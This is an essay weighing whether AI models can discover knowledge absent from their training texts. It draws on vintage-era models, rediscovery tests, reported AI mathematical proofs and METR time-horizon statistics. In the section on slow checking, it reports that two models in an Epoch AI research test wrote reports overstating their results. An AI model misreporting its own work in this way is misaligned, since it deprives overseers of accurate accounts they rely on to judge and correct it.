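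Zahavy concedes, however, that a model might notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. If it also had Einstein's physical assumptions, it could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. They had found nearly the right equations by 1913 but dropped them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. But Zahavy argues that the model could not come up with the assumptions itself. To remedy this, Zahavy proposes giving AI a physically consistent simulation of the world in which it can run thought experiments.

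Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would rather run a test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggests training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would consider it artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein's central insight, that acceleration mimics gravity, dates from 1907, so the training data would already include it. The model would still need to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which Einstein realized in 1912 and 1913, but much of the remaining work was the mathematical search that Zahavy thinks AI can do. A 1906 cutoff would better test the jump. Wolf suggests testing models on a recent discovery missing from their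 training data, which avoids the shortage of old text but requires someone to find an equally important discovery and keep it out of the data.

### What the texts of the 1500s contained

Copernicus had the same books as everyone else. In Ptolemy's system, the motion of every planet includes a part that is synchronized with the Sun, and Ptolemy gives no reason for this. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the pattern is expected, because we are watching the planets from a moving Earth. Readers of Ptolemy had had this clue for about 1,400 years. Copernicus also cited ancient authors who had believed that the Earth moves. So his idea went against most of the knowledge of the day, rather than all of it as Wolf suggests.

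This undermines the claim that old texts could not have led anyone to a new theory. A language model might still have failed to find it, but not for lack of information. Nearly all human readers missed the clue. Felin and Holweg predict that their model would have called Galileo's view delusional, and a post from the Vatican Observatory points out that this resembles the Inquisition's own verdict that the view was foolish and absurd.

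Felin and Holweg's account of how a model judges truth is also too simple. A language model learns to predict both Ptolemy's sentences and Copernicus's, and predicting an argument well can require some grasp of how it works. How often a claim appears in the training data will affect what the model asserts by default, but it need not prevent the model from comparing the two systems when asked. Felin and Holweg argued that models only imitate reasoning, partly because models failed well-known puzzles when the wording was changed slightly. They wrote in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and they acknowledged in a footnote that future systems might reason in the way they consider uniquely human.

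They also think discoverers have to believe more than the evidence supports, as the Wright brothers did about flight, because that belief leads them to collect new evidence. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* identifies this as one of the paper's two central arguments. On this view, a system that fits its beliefs to the evidence could never side with Galileo. The review's author replies that AI may still produce new knowledge. One reason to agree is that nobody has to believe a hypothesis to test it. A system could think that the Earth probably stands still and yet consider the alternative worth testing with a telescope.

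We have little direct evidence about what a real language model of the 1500s would do. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a very small model trained on Earth-centred texts that did not reason its way to a Sun-centred system. The experiment does not show what a larger model could do.

### What reading could not supply

Other discoveries did need new data. Johannes Kepler showed in 1609 that Mars moves in an ellipse. He first tried a circular orbit but rejected it because it missed Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the apparent width of the Moon. Older observations were uncertain by about ten minutes, so they could not have revealed the error. A model trained in 1550 would have had no good reason to prefer an ellipse, however well it reasoned.

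The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha describes Kepler's work as almost purely data analysis, because Brahe had already made the observations and earlier ideas about the solar system were little help in finding the ellipse. Kepler had to subtract the Earth's orbit from the measurements before he knew what that orbit was, and he did the calculations by hand over hundreds of pages. So a model with a cutoff of 1601, when Brahe died, might have had a real chance of finding the ellipse if it had Brahe's tables, but it would have had almost none without them, even with the same books in its training data.

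*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* makes the same point about superintelligence. Learning means choosing among hypotheses that could explain the data. Three pictures of an apple are compatible with too many laws of nature to single out the law of gravity, no matter how long the learner thinks about them. This is the soundest part of the 1500s argument, because it applies to any learner, human or artificial, and depends on the content of the data rather than their age.

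The argument has a mathematical version. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala have a theory of why language models state falsehoods, in which the true statements missing from the training data are hidden among a much larger number of false ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) shows that, under that theory's assumptions, no learning algorithm can make discoveries. The crucial assumption is, roughly, that the training data give no strong reason to prefer one unseen statement to another. The paper replaces it with the assumption that discoveries lie on a small frontier of plausible conjectures, with far more falsehoods beyond it.

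Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Suppose there are a billion statements that nobody has yet made, and 1,000 of them are true. If a model cannot tell them apart, each guess has a chance of

1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in a million

Now suppose that the model can pick out a frontier of 10,000 conjectures that contains half of the true ones. Each guess from the frontier has a chance of

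500 / 10,000 = 1 in 20

A laboratory that could test 20 conjectures a week would then make about one discovery a week, while one that guessed blindly would wait about a thousand years. So the proof of impossibility assumes that old knowledge gives almost no guidance on where to look for new knowledge. Copernicus is a counterexample, since the coincidence in Ptolemy's system pointed to one particular alternative. But the frontier is also an assumption, which the paper bases on how scientists work. Even a model that can locate the frontier needs some way to determine which conjectures are true.

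People after 1500 found this out by building instruments and doing experiments over several centuries, but observation alone was not enough. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an apparatus to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed carrier of light, and found no sign of it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects. Einstein proposed his alternative 18 years later. Someone who had read only work published through 1886 would have lacked the result, but most physicists who knew it also failed to draw Einstein's conclusion.

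An AI that can do experiments is therefore a different case from one that can only read. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, tried to find out how different in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), which describes Albert, a system built around an ordinary language model. Researchers put Albert into five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five laws, which the researchers designed to differ completely from those on Earth so that Albert could not have learned them from its training texts. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to try, and a third carries them out with three to six simulated instruments. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours.

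With the language model GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal laws but only two in chemistry. It found no more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics with either model. The scoring was somewhat generous, because ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize wrong answers. The worlds are also small and much tidier than a real laboratory, and people chose the laws and the instruments. Even so, by doing experiments, Albert found laws that were in no text it had read. ARIA leaves open whether such systems can invent entirely new categories, which is closer to what Zahavy and Wolf have in mind.

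The thought experiment is also unfair because it requires a single model to do at once, with no new observations, what many millions of people did over five centuries. A scholar from 1500 who had those five centuries to think, but only the books of the time, would presumably not have discovered DNA either. A fairer test would let the model request any experiment that was possible at the time and receive the results.

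### Are we in the position of the 1500s?

The second step of the argument assumes that knowledge has grown exponentially. There is no agreed unit of knowledge, so we can't check this directly. World output is a poor substitute, but it does depend on what people know how to do, and its growth rate has risen greatly since 1500.

By De Long's preferred figures, world output grew about 700-fold between 1500 and 2000. At 3% a year, it would take another 220 years to grow that much again. So even if we accept the comparison, a present model would be unable to reach the knowledge of roughly the year 2240. People who forecast AI mostly disagree about the next five or ten years. For a five-year forecast, the strict comparison is a model from 1500 working out what people knew in 1505, which it would probably have done quite well.

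The sceptics also have a better argument, based on the change in growth rates. Five years of growth at 3% adds 16% to output, an increase that took nearly two centuries at the average rate before 1500. If the growth of knowledge has sped up similarly, a collection of texts now goes out of date much faster, and being unable to learn after training would handicap a model more in 2026 than in 1500. This is a good reason to doubt a model that stops learning, but it depends on a difference between the two eras rather than a similarity.

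Self-similarity also preserves only ratios, and language models need a very large absolute amount of text. The 359 astronomy textbooks come to 76,000 pages, or about 30 million words at 400 words a page. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears slightly more than that by the age of five. They put the training data of a leading model in early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens, each roughly a word, which is over 400,000 times as much as the textbooks contain. Astronomy was only part of what people wrote. *Talkie*, a blog post about the vintage model of that name, estimates that text from before 1931 could come to well over a trillion tokens, but people wrote most of that long after the 1500s.

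A model of the 1500s might therefore do badly because it had too little text to learn to reason at all, not because of the limits of its era's knowledge. Felin and Holweg's comparison with children shows that people can learn to reason from much less. Current training methods cannot, so the failure of a model trained on so little text would be weak evidence about one trained on trillions of words.

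Today's texts differ in kind from those of 1500 in some ways. They describe calculus, statistics and controlled experiments, which give a model methods for finding things out. A writer in 1500 could describe none of these in their modern form, and nobody then could check a proof by machine. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute, found no example of a language model making a new conceptual discovery. It predicted that mathematics would come first, because a computer can check a new proof in full. By January 2026, according to Zahavy, AI systems had produced verified solutions to open research questions. An AI system for mathematics can thus go beyond what people have written without new observations, such as those from a telescope, because the checker corrects its mistakes.

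The thought experiment also puts a language model in a century when nobody could have built one. Training a model takes computers, and modern computers depend on physics that nobody knew even in 1875. People who can build a language model can also connect it to laboratories, proof checkers and other machines. If we imagined the model of the 1500s with those connections too, it would no longer be limited to reading.

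### What AI can do with present knowledge

Even if we accept both premises, the conclusion applies only to a model trained on today's texts. It doesn't limit a model trained on later texts, which would include whatever people and AI systems find out in the meantime, or a system built on different principles. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that even someone who thinks human-level AI requires an invention as big as deep learning should give that invention about a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. This figure is a rough guess, because it depends on how often such inventions have come in the past, and there have been very few. But an argument that rules out superintelligence has to cover these later systems too, and the 1500s argument covers only the current kind.

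Much of what people hope or fear from AI also requires no new knowledge. METR measures time horizons on tasks that skilled people can already do. An AI that could do most office work at human level would transform the economy even if it produced no new scientific ideas, and one that could carry out known kinds of cyberattack would be dangerous.

Suppose a machine in the 1500s had known only what scholars of the time knew, but could do their work as well as they could and run as a thousand copies. It could have calculated planetary tables, translated manuscripts and compared medical records from different cities. On Kremer's theory, in which more minds produce more ideas, science would have sped up even if no copy was more original than the average scholar. The machine would have had to keep learning from what people observed, and somebody would have had to build better instruments, but modern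 knowledge might still have arrived well before the twentieth century.

Wolf would probably reply that this misses what matters most, because he thinks one or two paradigm shifts a year account for most scientific progress and the rest is mostly noise. If so, an AI that did all the ordinary work would barely change the pace of progress. That seems to undervalue ordinary work. The RAND commentary gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which earned its creators a Nobel Prize. It solved a computational problem that scientists already understood, and it needed no new concept to be useful to biologists. Kepler's case suggests that ordinary work also makes paradigm shifts possible, since he needed Brahe's decades of measurements.

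### The optimistic use of the same comparison

Comparing eras can also support the opposite conclusion. In 1875, an educated person could reasonably have thought that physicists knew most of the fundamental principles of nature, and would have been wrong. If we are as ignorant of our future as that person was of ours, we are probably underestimating what is possible, including what AI can do. According to Wolf, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to produce a century's discoveries in five to ten years, a "compressed 21st century". Someone in 1900 might have found the actual twentieth century as hard to believe as we find this forecast.

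A sceptic and an optimist can therefore both start from the premise that the future holds discoveries we can't imagine. The sceptic infers that an AI trained on our texts can't imagine them either, and the optimist infers that our doubts about AI will look as foolish as old doubts about flying machines. We can't tell from the comparison with the 1500s which of them is right, because it doesn't show who or what will make the discoveries.

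The optimistic version also has a weakness. Since about 1700 people have often underrated how much the following century would change, but for most of history they could have expected little change and been right. On De Long's figures, output only tripled between the year 1 and 1500. A Roman who predicted a transformation within a few generations, because earlier people had failed to foresee Rome, would have been wrong. The comparison gives us some reason to expect surprises, but we can't tell from it when they will come, and some of them could be that a problem is harder than we thought.

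The part of the 1500s argument that holds is that a system that only reads a fixed collection of texts cannot settle a question those texts leave open, however long it thinks. The texts of 1550 could not settle whether planets move in ellipses, and the same limit applies today to anything nobody has yet measured. The limit will be tightest where evidence is slow to collect. An AI can check a proof in minutes, but finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless the AI finds a reliable sign that appears sooner.

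## Can AI go beyond the texts it learned from?

Nobody has trained a language model on the writings of the 1500s and then looked for modern science in its output. The largest experiment of this kind uses a much later cutoff, the end of 1930. Its vintage model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the cutoff because American works up to that date are out of copyright.

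### What talkie can do

To see how well talkie anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They calculated how surprising the model found each one:

surprise = −log₂(P) / n

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the text, and n is the text's length in bytes, at roughly one byte per letter. A small difference in score means a large difference in probability. If one 100-letter description scores 0.2 higher than another, talkie assigns it a probability about a million times lower, since 0.2 × 100 = 20 and 2²⁰ is about a million.

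Average surprise rises after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Part of the rise may come from new vocabulary rather than a lack of foresight. A sentence about a satellite contains words that few people used in 1930, so its measured surprise would be high even if the event were easy to predict.

Talkie's answers to direct questions are easier to interpret, though they can mislead too. According to The Decoder, they treat a second world war as unlikely and describe the present as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. But the answers don't consistently reflect the perspective of 1930, because talkie's training texts cover many decades and it mixes them up. The history blog resobscura, in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, reports that talkie sometimes names James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current American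 president. A poor forecast for 2026 might therefore be based on texts from the 1850s.

Levine and colleagues also gave vintage models a test of programming in Python, a language that dates from 1991. Each model saw a few Python functions as examples and then had 100 attempts at each problem, with one correct attempt enough to pass. This is generous. A model that is right 1% of the time passes with a probability of

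1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Even so, the vintage models did far worse than modern models of the same design, whose training text included computer code. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily as Levine and colleagues trained them with more computing power. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one problem, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

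Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copied the example with small random changes could also produce the right answer in 100 attempts. The programming test does show that a model can learn a little of a skill that is absent from its training texts, if someone supplies examples.

For a broader comparison, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on web pages. The twin did better on standard tests. About half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. They suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. Models trained on old books transcribed by conventional software learned only 30%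 as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. So old text seems to teach general language skills nearly as well as modern text does, at least for models of this size.

Keeping later knowledge out of talkie proved difficult. When someone asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, first elected in 1932, and listed several of his New Deal laws. It also produced information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can cause such leaks. Levine and colleagues had built a filter to find anachronisms, but it missed some. They also used Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which introduced modern habits. For example, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists after this training.

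### Clues about relativity and quanta

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis is closer to the test that Hassabis proposed, in which a model with an early cutoff has to rediscover Einstein's physics. Hla trained the 3.3-billion-parameter model on texts from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of the results of landmark experiments that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. The model generated text stating that light is made up of definite quantities of energy and suggesting that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. Einstein published the first idea in 1905 and arrived at the second in 1907.

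Hla saw glimpses of intuition in these answers, but thought the model was too small for meaningful reasoning. There are other reasons for doubt. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so a sentence about light coming in separate pieces could reword something in the training texts. Hla also knew which experiments had turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from thousands of other results, most of which led nowhere.

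A stronger test would ask what follows from the idea. Einstein used it to explain how light knocks electrons out of metal:

E = hf − W

In the equation E = hf − W, E is the greatest energy an electron can carry away, h is Planck's constant, f is the frequency of the light and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal. Brighter light of the same colour should therefore release more electrons but not faster ones. If a model produced that prediction without help, we would have much better evidence that it understood the sentence about quantities of energy.

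### Kepler's problem in disguise

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha avoided the shortage of old text by disguising the problem and giving it to a modern model, ChatGPT Pro. He simulated two planets orbiting a star for 30 years, on paths similar to those of the Earth and Mars, and recorded where the star, the second planet and a fixed pole star would appear from the first planet. This gave about 15,000 observations, accurate to a thousandth of a degree, roughly ten times better than Brahe's. He removed the labels, told the model that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment, and asked for the simple, almost geometrical rule behind them.

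ChatGPT Pro worked for 67 minutes. It guessed that some of the numbers were angles and tried circles with different centres, much as Ptolemy had. It noticed that the pattern repeated after 2.1 time units, the simulated Mars's year, which is close to the observation Kepler started from. But it then added more cycles to improve the fit. Later it found that the sum of two circular motions worked well, which amounts to both planets circling the star. It never reached ellipses, and its final report described a "rotating ray / breathing-orbit system". When Panchekha revealed the answer, ChatGPT Pro spent another 41 minutes checking it and agreed that the data supported it.

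Panchekha concluded that the model had Copernicus's insight but not Kepler's. He thinks he may have made the problem too hard by hiding that the positions were on a sphere, and he tried it only once. Still, ChatGPT Pro could have rejected its circles as Kepler did, because the error that made Kepler give up his circle, 0.13 degrees, is more than 100 times the rounding in Panchekha's numbers. Instead, it reported that it was unsure of the exact law.

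### Why these failures prove little

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is six operations per parameter per token. For talkie this gives

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²²

operations, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Talkie also had about a fiftieth as much text as a leading model of early 2024. Levine and colleagues planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3 next, which suggests that talkie itself is weaker than a system from 2020. GPT-3 had read about all of twentieth-century physics and still made no discoveries in the subject. We would expect a model of talkie's size to make none whatever its cutoff date, so its failure tells us almost nothing about the limits of old knowledge.

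A success would be hard to interpret for a different reason. If talkie described nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938, it might have derived the idea, or its training data might have included a mislabelled book. The second explanation would be more likely, since talkie can describe the United Nations, which was founded in 1945.

### Proofs that were in no text

Current systems offer better evidence, because nobody can leak an answer that nobody has. The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

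ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

extended to complex numbers, and conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the formula can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is the same as the statement of the hypothesis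 in Lean's standard library, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written independently in different languages, then accepted the whole argument.

Few people had expected this so soon. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on Metaculus were predicting the 2040s as recently as July, and still predicting 2035 just before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050.

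Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps outside Alpöge's expertise, and he warned that his own summary of them might make no sense. Other results needed less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's models produced most of the 377 results the company released in October from a single prompt each.

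Mathematicians are still working out how original the proof is. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into an estimate and two deductions. The estimate is an upper bound on certain sums over primes. If the zeta function had a zero off the line, these sums would exceed the bound. A symmetry of the function then puts all the remaining zeros on the line. The difficult part is the estimate, which relies on very long chains of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another.

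Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on a first look the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis seems to use the full power of the Langlands programme, a large body of work connecting number theory with other fields. That suggests the proof combines existing tools in a new way. But Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, thinks it has "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, which mostly combined ideas that people had already toyed with. His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough.

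The distinction may matter less than it seems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection recombines what people already know. If recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a system that can only recombine its texts is much less limited than the 1500s argument assumes.

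We should know more once people can read the proof. *Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) describes how Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, cut it to about 76,000 lines within five days. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page explanation, which is still incomplete. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one of the main bounds unproved.

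Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Linear programming means making a quantity such as profit as large as possible when every constraint is a linear inequality. The choices that satisfy the constraints form a many-sided solid, and the best one is at a corner. OpenAI's first result is an algorithm that always finds this corner in a number of arithmetic steps bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints, however many digits the data have. The mathematician Steve Smale included the search for such an algorithm in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

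The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the edges always connects any two corners. Lean has checked the disproof. The result also rules out solving the first problem by moving along the edges from corner to corner, because that can't always be fast if some of the shortest paths are extremely long.

AI has also found weaknesses that experts missed. HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found with one researcher, in 60 hours and for about $100,000. The attack halves the key's effective strength. If forging a signature was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps, it would now take about 2⁶⁴, which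 is 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or average what people have written, but they don't show that a model can do without new evidence where evidence is needed. Whether a mathematical statement follows from its axioms doesn't depend on new observations, and HAWK's designers had published exactly how it works, so in both cases everything needed for the answer was available from the start. In 1550, the evidence needed to work out the shape of Mars's orbit was not yet available.

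### Where checking is slow

The record is weaker in research that depends on experiments or on judgment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. This resembles Wolf's suggestion to test AI on a discovery missing from its training data. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their test had the same problem with leaked knowledge as talkie.

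*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers read the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to measure a success rate, but the failure fits METR's finding in November that models do much worse when tasks call for judgment.

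A quick, reliable check helps because it stops mistakes from accumulating. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Without a check, the chance that the whole proof is right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. If a computer instead rejects each wrong step at once and the model tries again, it will finish after about 10,010 attempts. Real proofs are harder than this, because a model can take many valid steps in a useless direction. But checking turns an almost hopeless task into a manageable one without making the model any better at single steps.

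The price of checking an idea also matters. If one idea in a thousand works, the chance of finding at least one that works after n tests is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. At $100 per test, $5,000 pays for 50 tests and gives a 5% chance of success. At ten cents per test, it pays for 50,000 and success is nearly certain. Epoch AI's models could measure whether a training method worked, but each measurement took time and money. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, only an expert reader could judge whether the work was good.

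Checks also help during training, since a company can automatically reward a model for every answer that passes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, argues in a passage quoted by thezvi that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Epoch AI's result suggests that AI had not become very good at improving AI by October, at least when it came to inventing training methods on a modest budget.

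Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the limit of AI between deduction and experiment. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure is weak evidence for such a limit, because physicists have been looking for such a theory for most of a century. But the article is right that choosing between consistent theories eventually requires an experiment.

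Checking can't be the whole explanation. Panchekha's model could easily have compared its circles with the data, but it still stopped too early. A check is also useful only if it tests the right statement. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying an earlier OpenAI result on fluid flow did not match the written proof. Programs can't yet confirm that a question was worth asking, either.

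### An experiment that would settle more

The successes and failures so far differ in several ways. The mathematical problems had precise statements, answers that were easy to check and, in Alpöge's case, an expert guide. The research questions lacked some or all of these. To test whether the checking matters, someone could give one model the same 100 unpublished but solved problems twice, once with an automatic checker and once without, and have people grade the final answers in both cases. If the model solved 40 with the checker and 20 without, the gap would be about three times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance.

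Simulated laboratories could extend the test to science, where the answer isn't already contained in the question. Researchers could start with ARIA's artificial worlds and let an AI do 10 experiments in some runs and 10,000 in others. They could include both laws that the AI can express with familiar concepts and laws that require a new one. If success rose with the number of experiments for both kinds of law, slow checking would be the main obstacle, and faster laboratories would help. If the AI still couldn't find the laws that require a new concept after 10,000 experiments, that would strongly support Zahavy and Wolf's view that the models themselves lack something.

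Vintage models, trained only on texts from before a certain date, could test whether the knowledge of an era limits what a model can discover. Researchers would need to train them at several sizes on texts from before 1907, and train a matching model on modern texts for each. They would also need to ask the vintage models hundreds of questions about later events, to check whether later information had leaked into the training texts. The models should be able to request any experiment that was possible at the time, without hints from someone who knows the answer. To count as a rediscovery of general relativity, a theory would have to predict the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, without any constant adjusted to fit it. One small model's failure would still mean little. But if the modern models became better at solving new problems as they grew and the vintage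 models did not, that would be real evidence of such a limit.

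## Do the graphs measure capability?

We need a scale to say how fast a model's problem-solving improves, and the choice of scale can decide the shape of the curve. We can count chips and say that one data centre has twice as many as another, but ability has no natural unit. If one model solves every problem that another solves and some more, it is better, but that comparison gives us no basis for calling it twice as good or 10% better.

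When only the order of the scores is meaningful, any scoring rule that gives better models higher numbers is equally valid. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so progress looks linear. Replacing each score s with 2ˢ gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of one year. Taking square roots of the original scores gives 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, so progress seems to be slowing.

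METR's chart raises this problem because a time horizon is, in effect, a test score on a stretched scale. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the horizon. If β is 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds on every task, so a 50% chance becomes 67% and a 90% chance becomes 95%.

The last column shows how this affects the average score on a whole test. Each model's score is calculated from METR's formula, with β equal to 1, for a hypothetical test whose task lengths run from one second to 30 hours, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

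| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 70% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 76% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 89% |

Between the last two models the horizon more than doubled, while the score rose by less than six points. The same models can therefore be accurately described as making steady progress towards a ceiling of 100%, based on their scores, or as growing exponentially with no ceiling in sight, based on their horizons. Self-similarity also depends on the scale, since a steadily doubling horizon is self-similar but the matching percentages are not.

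Nguyen and Fithian found much the same in METR's real data. They estimated each AI's ability from its successes and failures, on a scale where adding a fixed amount multiplies the odds of success on every task by a fixed factor. When they rescaled these abilities and raised two to the resulting power, they reproduced METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So ability rose roughly linearly over the period when horizons, measured in hours, seemed to grow exponentially.

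### Is human time a natural unit?

One reply is that METR had good reasons to measure tasks in hours, and there are no comparable reasons to use the square root of an hour. Hours have a true zero, they add up, and employers pay for them. A model that moves from one-hour to two-hour tasks can do work that costs twice as much in wages.

I think this reply justifies human time as a measure of tasks, but not yet as a measure of models. A student who moves from 100-page books to 200-page books has not become twice as good a reader, even though pages are a good unit for books. We have to check whether a doubling of human time is the same step in difficulty at every point on the scale.

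On METR's software tasks, the time people need predicts how hard a task is for AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from the results of many models and compared it with the logarithm of human time. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation, with each unit of difficulty corresponding to 2.26 times as much human time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that a single curve also fits the horizons of models released between June 2023 and February 2026 on a different set of tasks. But a language model estimated the human times for those tasks, and its estimates may partly reflect how hard the tasks are for AI, which would make the fit look better than it is.

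On other tasks, the time a person needs is a weaker predictor of whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR follow-up in which it predicted little about success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of paid work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test uses software jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but price did not correlate with the models' success, and METR doesn't know why.

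Even where human time predicts difficulty, equal multiples of it may not be equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, using two linked equations:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ T) + deviation

Here p is the chance of success, α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and T is the human time. The function f converts time into average difficulty, and the deviation allows for tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length. METR's method in effect assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f curve, requiring only that average difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. They fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. The curves predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

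The fitted f is nearly straight except for a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. That stretch covers almost four doublings of human time, or more than two years of progress at METR's long-run rate. An AI with a 15-minute horizon was therefore only slightly more capable than one with a four-minute horizon. The correction changes the estimates most for six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

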